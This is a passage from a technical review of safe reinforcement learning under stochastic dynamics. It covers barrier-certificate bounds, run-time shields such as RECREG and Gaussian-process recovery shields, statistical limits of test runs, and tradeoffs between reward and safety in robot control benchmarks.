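b(μ) − Lσ ≥ 0.95 b(s),

where μ is the predicted mean of the next state, σ its total standard deviation and L the barrier's Lipschitz constant, which the network's design limits to 1. If b(s) is 0.5 and b(μ) is 0.49, an action with σ = 0.01 passes, because 0.48 is above 0.475. With σ = 0.02, the left side is 0.47 and the planner rejects the action. It therefore keeps a greater distance where the predicted noise is larger.

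The paper tested PECTS in simulation on three vehicle models with Gaussian noise. In one task, the vehicle follows a circle between two walls, and in the other it drives to a goal among obstacles. The most similar planner in the comparison also learns the dynamics, but it penalises states that a learned classifier labels unsafe instead of using a barrier condition. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,000 test runs, 200 for each of five trained policies.

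| Method | Car, circle: reward | Car, circle: safe runs | Car, goal: success | Car, goal: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 1,154 | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Planner with safety classifier | 1,239 | 89.5% | 77.4% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,262 | 94% | 3.4% | 84.8% |
| CPO | 266 | 100% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

PECTS was the only method with no violations in any of the six combinations of vehicle and task. PECTS and the planner with the classifier trained for 500 episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO trained for 5,000. The barrier condition reduced reward somewhat on easier tasks. For example, when a unicycle robot followed the circle, both planners were safe in every run, but PECTS received 6% less reward.

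The theoretical safety guarantee for PECTS is much weaker than these results. The barrier network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the only guaranteed limit on an unexpected drop in it is 2. With this limit, Freedman's bound on the violation probability stayed close to 100% throughout an example run in which the car never hit a wall.

The paper therefore derives a second bound, which uses a smaller cutoff for the drop and adds the probability that any step exceeds it. With a cutoff of about 0.007, the car's noise has only a 0.01% chance of causing a larger drop over 25 steps. The new bound was close to zero for 25 steps but rose near the walls for 40 and 50 steps.

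The run lasts 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, or 1,000 steps. After K steps, the proof can use only 0.95^K of the initial margin, which is 28% after 25 steps (half a second) and almost nothing after 1,000. The bound for the full run is therefore close to 100%, however safe the car is.

The proof also relies on two conditions that the paper did not verify. Every state in which b is non-negative must be safe, and the planner's margin must exceed the learned model's error at every step. Training encourages both. The learned barrier identified all the unsafe states in the plotted example, but verifying the first condition would require checking the whole state space, as is done for neural supermartingales. The paper also calculated the bounds from the true noise distribution, which a designer would not know in an unknown environment. The 1,000 safe runs per task are therefore better evidence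 that PECTS is safe than its theorem is.

### Recognising an empty bound

A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes almost nothing, as when it limits the violation probability to 98%. Papers often state the formula without inserting numbers for the task. A designer can insert them in a few minutes, using the number of steps in a full run and the barrier value at the start. If the formula contains α^K, the result is often close to 100% for long runs. A different barrier function or a larger α may help, but a more accurate estimate of the noise will not help much if α^K is already tiny.

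Test runs can show whether a bound is loose or wrong. Suppose the bound is 30% and three runs in 10,000 fail. The theorem may be correct, but the designer has to rely on the tests to estimate the risk. If the bound is 1.6% and 40 runs in 1,000 fail, at least one assumption is false, because the expected number of failures would be at most 16. The designer should first look for drops in b larger than the assumed limit, then for states in which the expected loss exceeds c.

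Some papers call a network a certificate because it satisfies the conditions on all training samples. However, a violation can easily fall between samples. With six state variables, a million samples are only as dense as a grid with ten values per variable. A proof needs both a method that covers the states between samples, such as Lipschitz bounds on a grid, and guaranteed bounds on the averages over noise. The proof also has to apply to the final policy. If training continues after the check, the designer has to run the check again, because even a small change to the policy can invalidate the certificate.

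## Correcting unsafe actions at run time

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and blocks it if a simpler, trusted backup controller might be unable to keep the system safe afterwards. The safety argument depends on the backup and the check, not on the policy, so the policy can be any neural network and can change without a new proof. The check can use a barrier condition or a learned estimate of the probability of a violation, but many shields directly predict what the backup would do.

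### Keeping a way back

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, build on a procedure with four steps at every decision:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the state that follows.
3. It simulates the backup controller from that state until the system reaches a region where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest.
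4. If the simulated run stays safe and gets there, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

A state that passes this test is recoverable. Without noise, one simulation is enough, because the real backup would follow the simulated path exactly. An action that passes leads to another recoverable state. If an action fails, the current state is still recoverable, so the backup can bring the system to rest.

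At 20 m/s, the braking car needs 20 metres to stop and covers 2 metres in each step of a tenth of a second. With 23 metres to go, the shield lets the car keep its speed for one more step, since 21 metres will remain. At 21 metres, another step would leave only 19, so the shield switches to the backup, which brakes and stops the car with 1 metre to spare.

Under noise, a single simulation shows only one of many possible outcomes. Suppose again that the road is wet on one stop in ten, that the car then needs 25 metres to stop, and that a proposed action would leave it 22. If the simulation draws the road condition at random, the action passes nine times in ten, although the backup would fail whenever the road is wet. If the simulation uses the average stopping distance, 20.5 metres, the action passes every time.

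### How many rollouts support which claim

The obvious fix is to simulate the backup many times with fresh noise and count the failures. If the backup fails with probability ε, n independent simulations (rollouts) all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n, so 459 rollouts without a failure rule out a failure probability above 1% with 99% confidence. To keep the failure probability of a 1,000-step run below 1%, the probability per step must be about 0.001% or less. Verifying that limit at the same confidence takes about 460,000 rollouts without a failure at every decision.

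Li and Bastani use rollouts to estimate how far noise can push the system off course. They assume the designer knows the dynamics and the noise distribution. Their backup policy plans a noise-free path to a resting point and keeps steering the system back towards that path. The shield uses N rollouts to fit a box around the deviations from the path at each time step, with one interval per state variable. It allows an action if every box, placed around the planned path, lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the resting region.

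Two kinds of error can occur. The real system may leave a box because of noise, with probability ε, or the rollouts may have been unusually mild, with probability δ, so that the boxes are too small. For n state variables, the paper requires

N ≥ [n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)] / ε².

The experiments used 1,500 rollouts and four state variables. With δ = 1%, the formula gives an ε of 16% at each time step. These errors add up over the manoeuvre, so with seven boxes the limit already exceeds 100%.

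The formula also gives a larger number of rollouts than necessary. A box in n variables has 2n sides. If a strip next to each side holds ε/(2n) of the probability, and each strip contains at least one rollout, the box misses at most ε of the probability. By this argument, (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) rollouts are enough. The table compares the calculations for four variables and δ = 1%.

| Calculation | Limit from 1,500 rollouts | Rollouts for a 1% limit | What the limit covers |
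|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Li and Bastani | 16% | about 600,000 | Leaving the box at one time step |
| Argument from the sides of the box | 3.6% | about 5,300 | Leaving the box at one time step |
| Counting failures, with none observed | 0.3% | 459 | Any failure during the manoeuvre |

Counting needs the fewest rollouts, but its result applies only to the state where the rollouts start. Boxes describe deviations from a path, so boxes computed from one state can be placed around a path from another. Li and Bastani reused boxes this way because fresh rollouts at every decision were too slow, but their proof requires boxes computed from the state being checked. Reused boxes can be too small. If brakes can be up to 10% weak, the stopping distance grows by up to 0.6 metres from 10 m/s and 5 metres from 30 m/s, so boxes computed at 10 m/s would be nine times too small at 30 m/s.

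Their other shortcut was to estimate the resting region from long simulations, which does not prove that the system stays there. They acknowledge that the two shortcuts break their guarantee. Even without the shortcuts, the theorem shows only that a recoverable state probably leads to another recoverable state, and it does not limit the risk over a whole run.

The shield still worked well in simulation. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and steering two kinds of point robot past obstacles, with small, bounded noise. In 50 scenarios with three random seeds each, the shield allowed no violations, while a shield designed for noise-free dynamics did only slightly better than no shield. With no violations in 150 runs, the failure rate could still be up to 2%, at 95% confidence. In the hardest task, the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20%.

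### A limit per decision and a limit per run

If a system has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, dynamic programming gives the lowest achievable probability of a safety violation after each action, without sampling. A probabilistic shield blocks every action for which this probability exceeds a chosen limit.

A shield that limits the risk of each action, calculated as if the safest actions will follow, can still allow a high risk over a whole run. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 decisions, and at each one it can take a shortcut past a staircase, with a 0.1% chance of falling, or a detour with no risk. The calculated risk of each shortcut is 0.1%, because the robot could take detours for the rest of the run, so a shield with a 0.1% limit allows it. But the shortcut earns more reward, so the policy takes it every time, and the chance of a fall during the run is 1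 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

Dividing a 1% limit for the whole run equally among the decisions prevents this, but it blocks every shortcut, even though ten of them would fit within the limit. For runs without a fixed end, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) suggests shares proportional to 1/(t + 1)², which give the first decision 61% of the total and the hundredth 0.006%.

They also describe a less wasteful rule, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each executed action from the remaining budget. After one shortcut the robot has about 0.9% left, and after ten it must take detours. Subtracting the future risk as well would count it again at the next decision.

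This rule can still let the total risk exceed the budget if some next states are riskier than others. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a narrow passage, where even the safest behaviour carries a 2% risk, or to open ground with no unavoidable risk. The average unavoidable risk is 1%, so the rule permits the action under a 1% budget. If the robot reaches open ground, it still has its 1% budget and can take shortcuts that use all of it. The total risk is then the average of 2% and 1%, or 1.5%.

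*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the policy assign a separate budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. In the example, the passage needs a budget of 2%, so open ground gets nothing. The paper proves that every policy that follows this rule meets the whole-run limit. If the program computes the lowest achievable risks exactly, the rule also excludes no safe policy that would earn more than the best one it allows.

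### RECREG and rules with memory

Some safety rules depend on earlier events. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a designer might require a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG handles regular safety properties, which are rules that a program can monitor with a fixed amount of memory. A monitor with 31 states counts the steps for the diver rule. Adding the monitor's state to the system's state turns the rule into a set of unsafe states.

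RECREG trains one policy for reward and another for the lowest violation probability. The second is the backup. The method has three modes:

- In exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the shield protects the system from the first step of training.
- In model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities from experience, and protection starts once the estimates are accurate enough.
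- In model-free mode, the program learns the backup's violation probability directly, and the guarantee applies once learning has converged.

Model-based mode needs a very large amount of data. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of visits required for each state-action pair is (H/ε)² multiplied by the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which the risk of an unsafe action must become apparent. With H = 10, ε = 0.1% and 100 states, this is 10 billion visits per pair.

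The theorem on the whole-run limit also appears to need an extra condition. It assumes that the backup's risk from the start is below ε and that the limits per decision add up to at most ε. Suppose ε is 1%, divided equally among 1,000 decisions, and the first step carries an unavoidable 0.9% risk, after which the system can stay safe. The shield runs the backup for that step, and the policy can then take a 0.001% risk at each of the other 999 decisions. The total risk can therefore reach nearly 1.9%, which exceeds ε. This would be solved by subtracting the starting risk from the budget before dividing it.

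Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which also knows the transition probabilities and allocates risk across next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
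| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

Each method falls slightly short of the requirement on one task, by no more than the reported error. ProbShield restricts the policy less in theory, but its returns were lower on all four tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the larger set of choices its policy faces, since it must choose budgets as well as actions.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

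Transition probabilities estimated from data can be badly wrong for rare events. If an action has not caused a collision in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its collision probability is zero, so a shield based on that estimate will always allow the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute an interval for each transition probability and assume that an adversary picks the worst values inside the intervals. They want 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, so in a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.005%. The upper limit on the collision probability is then 10% after 100 trials without a collision and 0.05% after 20,000. Even at 0.05%, twenty such decisions in one run would add up to a worst-case risk of about 1%.

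With too little data, the worst-case risk from the starting state exceeds the limit for the whole run, so no shield exists. This happened in a version of Pacman with slippery movement. Knowing which transitions are impossible helps, because the program can then set their probabilities to zero. Otherwise the designer has to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

The paper tested the method on two versions of each of three small tasks, with from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level, and their reward rose with more data. Shields based on point estimates often earned more but frequently missed the safety level with small and moderate sample sizes. The safety figures come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

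These shields protect both training and use, but only after someone has sampled every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which in practice requires a simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) instead uses a fixed set of past runs. The designer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The method calculates the worst-case chance of reaching a target without a violation, removes actions for which this chance is too low, and improves the old policy using only the remaining actions.

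They use a simpler interval that is much wider for rare events. The interval extends about 1.6 percentage points either side of the estimate at the confidence level and 20,000 trials of the example above, so a transition that never occurred could still have a probability as high as about 1.6%. They acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible.

Across 1,000 repetitions on each of four tasks, shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded results were better on average than the unshielded results as a whole, for every size of data set. The safety limit, which was 20% in three of the tasks and 1% in Pacman, applies to each state separately and ignores past risk, so risk can accumulate as in the staircase example. The evaluation also inferred safety from average reward, but a policy with a positive average can still cause some violations.

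### Predicting recovery with Gaussian processes

Tables of transition probabilities do not suit a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics. These statistical models predict a mean and a variance, which is larger where data are scarce. The shield uses formulas instead of rollouts to carry this uncertainty through the whole recovery manoeuvre, which gives an ellipsoid of likely states at each step. Every ellipsoid must lie inside the safe set, and the last one must lie inside a region where the backup can keep the system safe forever.

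The designer has to supply a linear backup controller and the safe region. The proof also assumes that disturbances have known bounds, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the predicted states are close to Gaussian. The proof divides the risk allowed over the whole run among the individual decisions. In a 1,000-step task, a limit of 0.01% per decision gives a limit of 10% for the whole run.

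The ellipsoids are smaller than this calculation requires. For a limit of 0.01%, their size is 3.72 standard deviations, which is correct for a single variable and one boundary. With four variables, a Gaussian state has about a 0.8% probability of falling outside such an ellipsoid. The probability of crossing one flat boundary at one moment is still at most 0.01%, but a manoeuvre can involve several boundaries and many moments, so a careful designer would divide the limit among them.

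In tests on ten simulated tasks with five training runs each, the shielded system had no violations at the end of training, though it had some earlier, before the model was accurate. The loss in reward varied widely. In a task that rewards a cart for moving at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded system scored 31, compared with 152 for CPO and 171 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO was safe in 98% of runs and PPO-Lagrangian in 81%.

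### Checking a finished policy with conformal reachability

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) check a policy before deployment and do not override its actions. They train a network to predict the system's path under that policy, then measure the network's errors on a separate set of real runs. With 999 such runs, a new run has at least a 90% probability of staying within the 900th smallest error of its predicted path. This calculation, called conformal prediction, works for any noise distribution, but new runs must come from the same policy and conditions as the measured ones.

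The program then takes N new starting states and widens each predicted path by the margin. Let V be the number of widened paths that avoid all unsafe states. The paper's lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where α is the chance that a run exceeds the margin and δ covers bad luck in the choice of starting states. The experiments used α = 10%, δ = 5% and N = 2,000. Even if every path passes, the bound is then only 83%. Certifying 99% would take, for example, α = 0.5%, δ = 0.1% and about 240,000 starting states.

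The theorem assumes that the margin is valid for every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α would fix this, and would weaken the guarantee only slightly when nearly all paths pass.

On the cart-pole task, the policies of Ma and colleagues had useful bounds for at least 50 steps, while none of the comparison methods had useful bounds beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, two comparison methods also had good bounds for long periods, but their drones mostly stayed in place and earned very little reward.

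The table summarises when each method protects the system, provided that its assumptions hold.

| Method | What the designer needs | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Li and Bastani | Known dynamics and noise | No protection; training is in simulation | Each decision, without a whole-run limit |
| RECREG, exact mode | Exact transition probabilities | From the first step | Whole run |
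| RECREG, learning modes | Enough experience of every state and action | Once the estimates are accurate | Whole run |
| Robust shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples of every action in every state | From the first step after sampling | Whole run |
| Gaussian-process shield, Goodall and Belardinelli | A backup and its safe region | Once the model is accurate | Whole run |
| Offline shield, Galesloot and colleagues | Past runs and the possible transitions | No contact with the real system | Each decision, without a whole-run limit |
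| Conformal check, Ma and colleagues | Real runs of the finished policy | None | A fixed number of steps, with no overrides |

### How shields fail

A shield can keep a system safe by never letting the learned policy act. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the Gaussian-process shield intervened at every step. The robot earned a reward of exactly 1,000 for staying upright for 1,000 steps and nothing for moving forward. An override rate near 100% and a return equal to that of the backup alone are signs of this problem. Allowing more time for recovery can help up to a point, but Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots need backups that can recover from a wider range of states.

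If engineers tune the backup under mild noise, the opposite happens and the shield intervenes too late. For example, if they test the car's backup only on dry roads and the shield's predictions also assume dry roads, the shield may wait at 20 m/s until only about 20 metres remain. On a wet road, the car then crashes. Ordinary tests can miss this problem because they don't reproduce the small margin the backup has when the shield hands over near the last moment. In the logs, violations follow soon after takeovers, and real recoveries leave the predicted region too often. If the region should contain 99% of recoveries and 8 out of 100 leave it, the assumed noise is too mild. Engineers should test the backup under the full noise, starting from the states where takeovers happen.

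The policy can also learn to depend on the shield. If training credits a rejected action with the outcome of the backup action that replaced it, the dangerous action looks as good as the safe one. RECREG instead gives each rejected action a value of zero, which works if rewards are never negative, as its proof assumes. If every permitted action has a negative value, the rejected actions look best. The Gaussian-process method stops simulated training runs at the first violation, so they earn no further reward, yet the finished policies were still unsafe without the shield. A designer can detect this dependence by running the policy without the shield in a simulator and by checking whether the override rate falls during training.

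Sometimes no action is within the limit. In the one-dimensional system with noise of standard deviation 0.25, even the safest action has a 0.006% risk at each step, so a limit of 0.001% per decision blocks every action in every state. Even if the limit is reasonable in other states, a large disturbance can push the system into a state where every action exceeds it. In such states, Galesloot and colleagues allow the action closest to the limit and others with nearly the same risk, although these actions exceed the limit. A designer should log these cases separately from ordinary overrides, with the predicted risk of the chosen action. If they are common, the system needs a less strict limit, a better backup or less noise.

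## Testing the policy and choosing between reward and safety

Test runs measure how often a finished controller fails, but a set of runs without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After estimating the risk, the designer still has to decide how much reward to give up to lower it. That decision depends on both the policy and the noise in the dynamics.

### What a clean record shows

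If a policy's true violation probability is p, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit, which is approximately 3/n. After 100 runs without a violation, the limit is therefore about 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

A policy needs to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true violation probability is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. A longer test of 17,000 runs can allow up to ten violations, because ten still give an upper bound just under 0.1%. The same policy passes this test about three times in four.

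The Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit on the failure probability for any number of observed failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) computes this limit at 90% confidence and approves a policy only if it is below a threshold. A run counts as a failure if the policy violates a constraint or does not complete its task. In a simulated car task, a policy trained with plain PPO passed when tested on task performance alone but failed when tested on safety alone. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method passed the safety test but failed the combined test.

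These calculations assume that the test runs are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the policy will be used. If the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, 3,000 runs from one starting state are all identical. The test runs also have to be as long as the real ones, because risk builds up over time.

### Why no number of runs proves certainty

Some requirements must hold with probability one, and even a very large test may not be enough to verify them. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples can show that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability one in a system with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. It proves that no procedure can show this reliably if the number of samples it uses depends only on the size of the system and the required confidence.

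The proof uses a very small system. In one of its states, the system moves to the target with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It will eventually reach the target if ε is positive, but never if ε is zero. The data from these two cases look the same until the move happens. Observing the move with 95% confidence takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) steps, which is about 3,000 for ε = 0.1% and 3 million for ε = 0.0001%. Nobody knows ε in advance, so no fixed number of samples is enough to tell the two cases apart. Checking a certificate that someone else proposes is impossible for the same reason.

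The same argument applies to the claim that a policy will never cause a violation, except that the rare step leads into the unsafe set instead of to the target. Test data can support an upper bound on the probability of a violation over a stated horizon, but they are not enough to distinguish a very small probability from zero.

Outside knowledge can remove the obstacle. Akshay and colleagues assume a known lower bound p_min on every transition probability that is not zero. If p_min is 1%, then 299 visits to a state without a particular transition show with 95% confidence that this transition is impossible. Their method uses samples to build a model of the system and calculates V(s), the expected number of steps to the target from state s. In the model, V falls by exactly 1 per step on average. In the real system, it falls by at least

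1 − Bη,

where B is the largest value of V and η is the sum of the errors in all the estimated probabilities. If this number is positive, V is a valid certificate for the real system.

The theorem requires extremely accurate estimates. Let D be the number of steps on the shortest route to the target from the state farthest from it. With p_min = 10% and D = 5, the total error can be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Errors in estimated frequencies shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes about 10¹⁵ samples. The program isn't given D either, so it has to use the largest possible value, which is one less than the number of states.

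In practice, the certificate seems to tolerate larger errors. Akshay and colleagues tested it on seven small systems, and it was valid in all of them, including three where 1 − Bη was negative. In a system with 100 states, 1 − Bη was −105.7, but V still fell by at least 0.96 per step on average. They could confirm this only because they knew the true probabilities, which a designer would not know.

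A designer might know p_min for a digital system whose randomness comes from a random number generator. Gaussian noise has no such minimum, because the probability of a disturbance approaches zero as its size grows.

### The price of a wider margin

Suppose a robot passes a round pillar 100 times in each run. At each pass, its sideways position has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The robot hits the pillar if the error towards it exceeds the planned margin. To keep the violation probability at 1% per run, the designer can allow a risk of about 0.01% per pass, which requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations, or 0.37 m. A limit of 0.1% per run requires a margin of 0.43 m.

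The robot goes round the pillar in a half-circle, so each extra metre of margin adds π metres to the route. Let each pass earn 2 points, minus 1 point for every metre the margin adds to the route, and suppose for now that collisions do not affect the reward.

| Violation probability per run | Margin, noise 0.1 m | Reward per run | Margin, noise 0.2 m | Reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 m | 103 | 0.61 m | 7 |
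| 1% | 0.37 m | 83 | 0.74 m | −34 |
| 0.1% | 0.43 m | 66 | 0.85 m | −68 |
| 0.01% | 0.48 m | 51 | 0.95 m | −99 |

Under the smaller noise, each tenfold reduction in risk requires about 5 or 6 cm of extra margin and lowers the reward by 15 to 20 points, so the robot can become very safe and still keep most of its reward. Doubling the noise doubles every margin, and at a 1% risk limit the robot then does best by staying at home and earning nothing. Reducing the noise through better steering may therefore help more than improving the algorithm.

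A narrow passage leaves no room for a detour. Suppose a wall faces the pillar, and the robot's centre has 0.7 m of free width between them. The safest path runs down the middle, with 0.35 m on each side, but 4.5% of runs along it still end in a collision under the smaller noise, and almost all do under the larger. Meeting a 1% limit requires 0.78 m of free width with the smaller noise and 1.56 m with the larger. If the passage is narrower than that and there is no other route, no policy can do the task within the limit, however long it is trained.

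### When a safer policy also earns more

In the table, safety only reduces reward. If a collision ends the run, safety also protects reward, because a robot that collides loses the reward from that pass and every later one.

| Margin, noise 0.1 m | Runs with a collision | Expected reward if a collision ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | practically all | 9 |
| 0.20 m | 90% | 53 |
| 0.29 m | 17% | 99 |
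| 0.37 m | 1% | 83 |

Up to about 0.29 m, widening the margin makes the robot safer and increases its reward. A learner that maximises reward alone would choose this margin and still crash in 17% of runs. Adding the safety constraint widens the margin to 0.37 m and lowers the reward by 16 points.

Whether a benchmark shows a conflict between reward and safety depends partly on when its episodes end. Lee and colleagues note that in Safety-Gymnasium, the navigation tasks and two of the locomotion robots have no failure condition, so every episode runs to its time limit. A robot that drives through a hazard in these tasks keeps earning reward. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, the robot has to stay upright to keep earning reward.

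Ending the episode at a violation can also encourage the deliberate failures described in the third section, if the expected reward for the rest of the episode is negative. The designer should check that this reward is positive, or add a violation penalty large enough to outweigh the negative reward avoided by stopping early.

### What mean cost hides

Many papers report only the average reward and average cost over test episodes. The crashing policy from the second section has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. It meets a budget of 1 on average, but the worst 10% of its episodes have a mean cost of 10. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) proposes calling a policy tail-safe only if the mean cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget. This mean is the CVaR of the whole episode's cost, and calculating it takes no extra test episodes.

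*SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the share of episodes without any violation alongside the usual averages. Its algorithm, a relative of CPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible reduction in cost, which leaves room to improve the reward. The paper compares it with about ten existing methods, all with a cost budget of zero. The table shows five methods on a task in which a point robot must reach goals among many hazards. "Safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

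| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

A designer for whom even one violation matters could choose the wrong policy by comparing mean costs. On one task, SB-TRPO and PCPO had the same mean cost, but SB-TRPO violated the constraint in 32% of episodes and PCPO in 19%. On another task, the PID Lagrangian method had a higher mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (27 against 18), but a larger share of its episodes had no violation (91% against 81%).

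Safe reward can favor unsafe policies. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward in the table although two thirds of its episodes contain a violation, because it earns so much in the remaining third. The paper therefore highlights the best safe reward only among methods that are safe in at least half of their episodes. Safe reward also favors violations when a policy's returns are negative, because a violation raises the score from a negative number to zero.

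A low violation rate can also mean that the policy did very little. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports how many of a task's safety rules each run tests. Suppose one policy lifts a glass in only 20% of runs and drops half of those glasses, while another always lifts the glass and drops it 15% of the time. The first has the lower violation rate per run, 10% against 15%, but it is far more likely to drop a glass it is holding.

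*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds signals from a vision–language model to PPO-Lagrangian and tests the method in a driving simulator. On the hard setting, violations fell from 39.2% to 26.0% of episodes, but passive behaviour may explain part of the improvement. The car had no cost and almost no reward in 28.6% of the new method's episodes, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian alone. Most of the new method's passive episodes came from two of its ten training runs. On the easy setting, the rate of catastrophes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

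### Benchmarks with little noise

In a noise-free simulator, the robot in the pillar example can plan a margin of zero, earn the full 200 points and never collide. With an error of 0.1 m, the same policy hits the pillar in half of its passes. A benchmark without noise would give this policy a better score than one that keeps a sensible distance, and would show no collisions for either.

Many standard tasks have nearly deterministic dynamics. The comparison table in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for robots that navigate by camera, lists Safety Gym as stochastic but not its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Many of these tasks run on the MuJoCo physics engine, which has no structured way to add disturbances, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). Test episodes still differ because the starting layout varies and the policy may sample its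 actions. This variation tests whether a policy copes with new layouts but is a poor test of whether it leaves room for error.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning tasks, is mostly deterministic because existing algorithms struggle with its constraints even without noise, and a clear baseline makes later failures easier to interpret. It includes one stochastic variant, a maintenance task with random machine failures. Good results on the deterministic tasks are a necessary first step, but they do not show how likely a policy is to violate constraints in a factory where machines break down.

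### Changing the noise between training and test

The most informative comparison for a designer is to train a policy under one level of noise and test it under others. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) does this for soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions, weighted by a setting called the temperature. Fewer actions are safe near an unsafe state, so a policy that has to avoid failure must act less randomly there and loses some of the bonus. A high temperature therefore pushes the policy away from unsafe states, even though no part of the training explicitly accounts for noise.

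The paper trained SAC without noise and with a large penalty for failure. It then tested each policy by taking its most probable action at every step and adding uniform random noise. The pendulum had to stay within 90 degrees of upright and earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees. The hopper, a one-legged robot, had to move forward without falling. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each. Noise is given as a percentage of the largest possible action.

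| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, ±40% | Pendulum, ±80% | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ±40% | Hopper, ±80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 93% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 70% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 60% |

The pendulum policies all looked perfectly safe without noise, but at ±80% noise one group always failed and another almost never did. The safer policies earned less reward, because the pendulum stayed closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures, some hopper policies stood still. The highest temperature was not the safest for the hopper, which failed in 11% of episodes at that setting even without noise.

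Success rates varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. For the hopper with a temperature of 0.8 and noise of ±60%, the mean success rate was 82%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. Chance variation over 100 test episodes would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points. A designer, who deploys only one policy, could therefore use the same settings and get one that copes well with the noise or one that does not.

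*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) distinguishes noise present in both training and testing from noise present only in testing. When PPO controlled a running robot under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell more when the policy had trained without noise. The paper also compared two safe reinforcement learning algorithms, CRPO and its successor PCRPO, which switch between improving reward and reducing cost. Both controlled a walking robot with action noise of 0.15 or 0.3 in training and testing. CRPO deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without. Training with noise may have led PCRPO to keep a larger margin, but the experiment does not test this explanation. It also does not show how either algorithm would handle noise that was absent from training.

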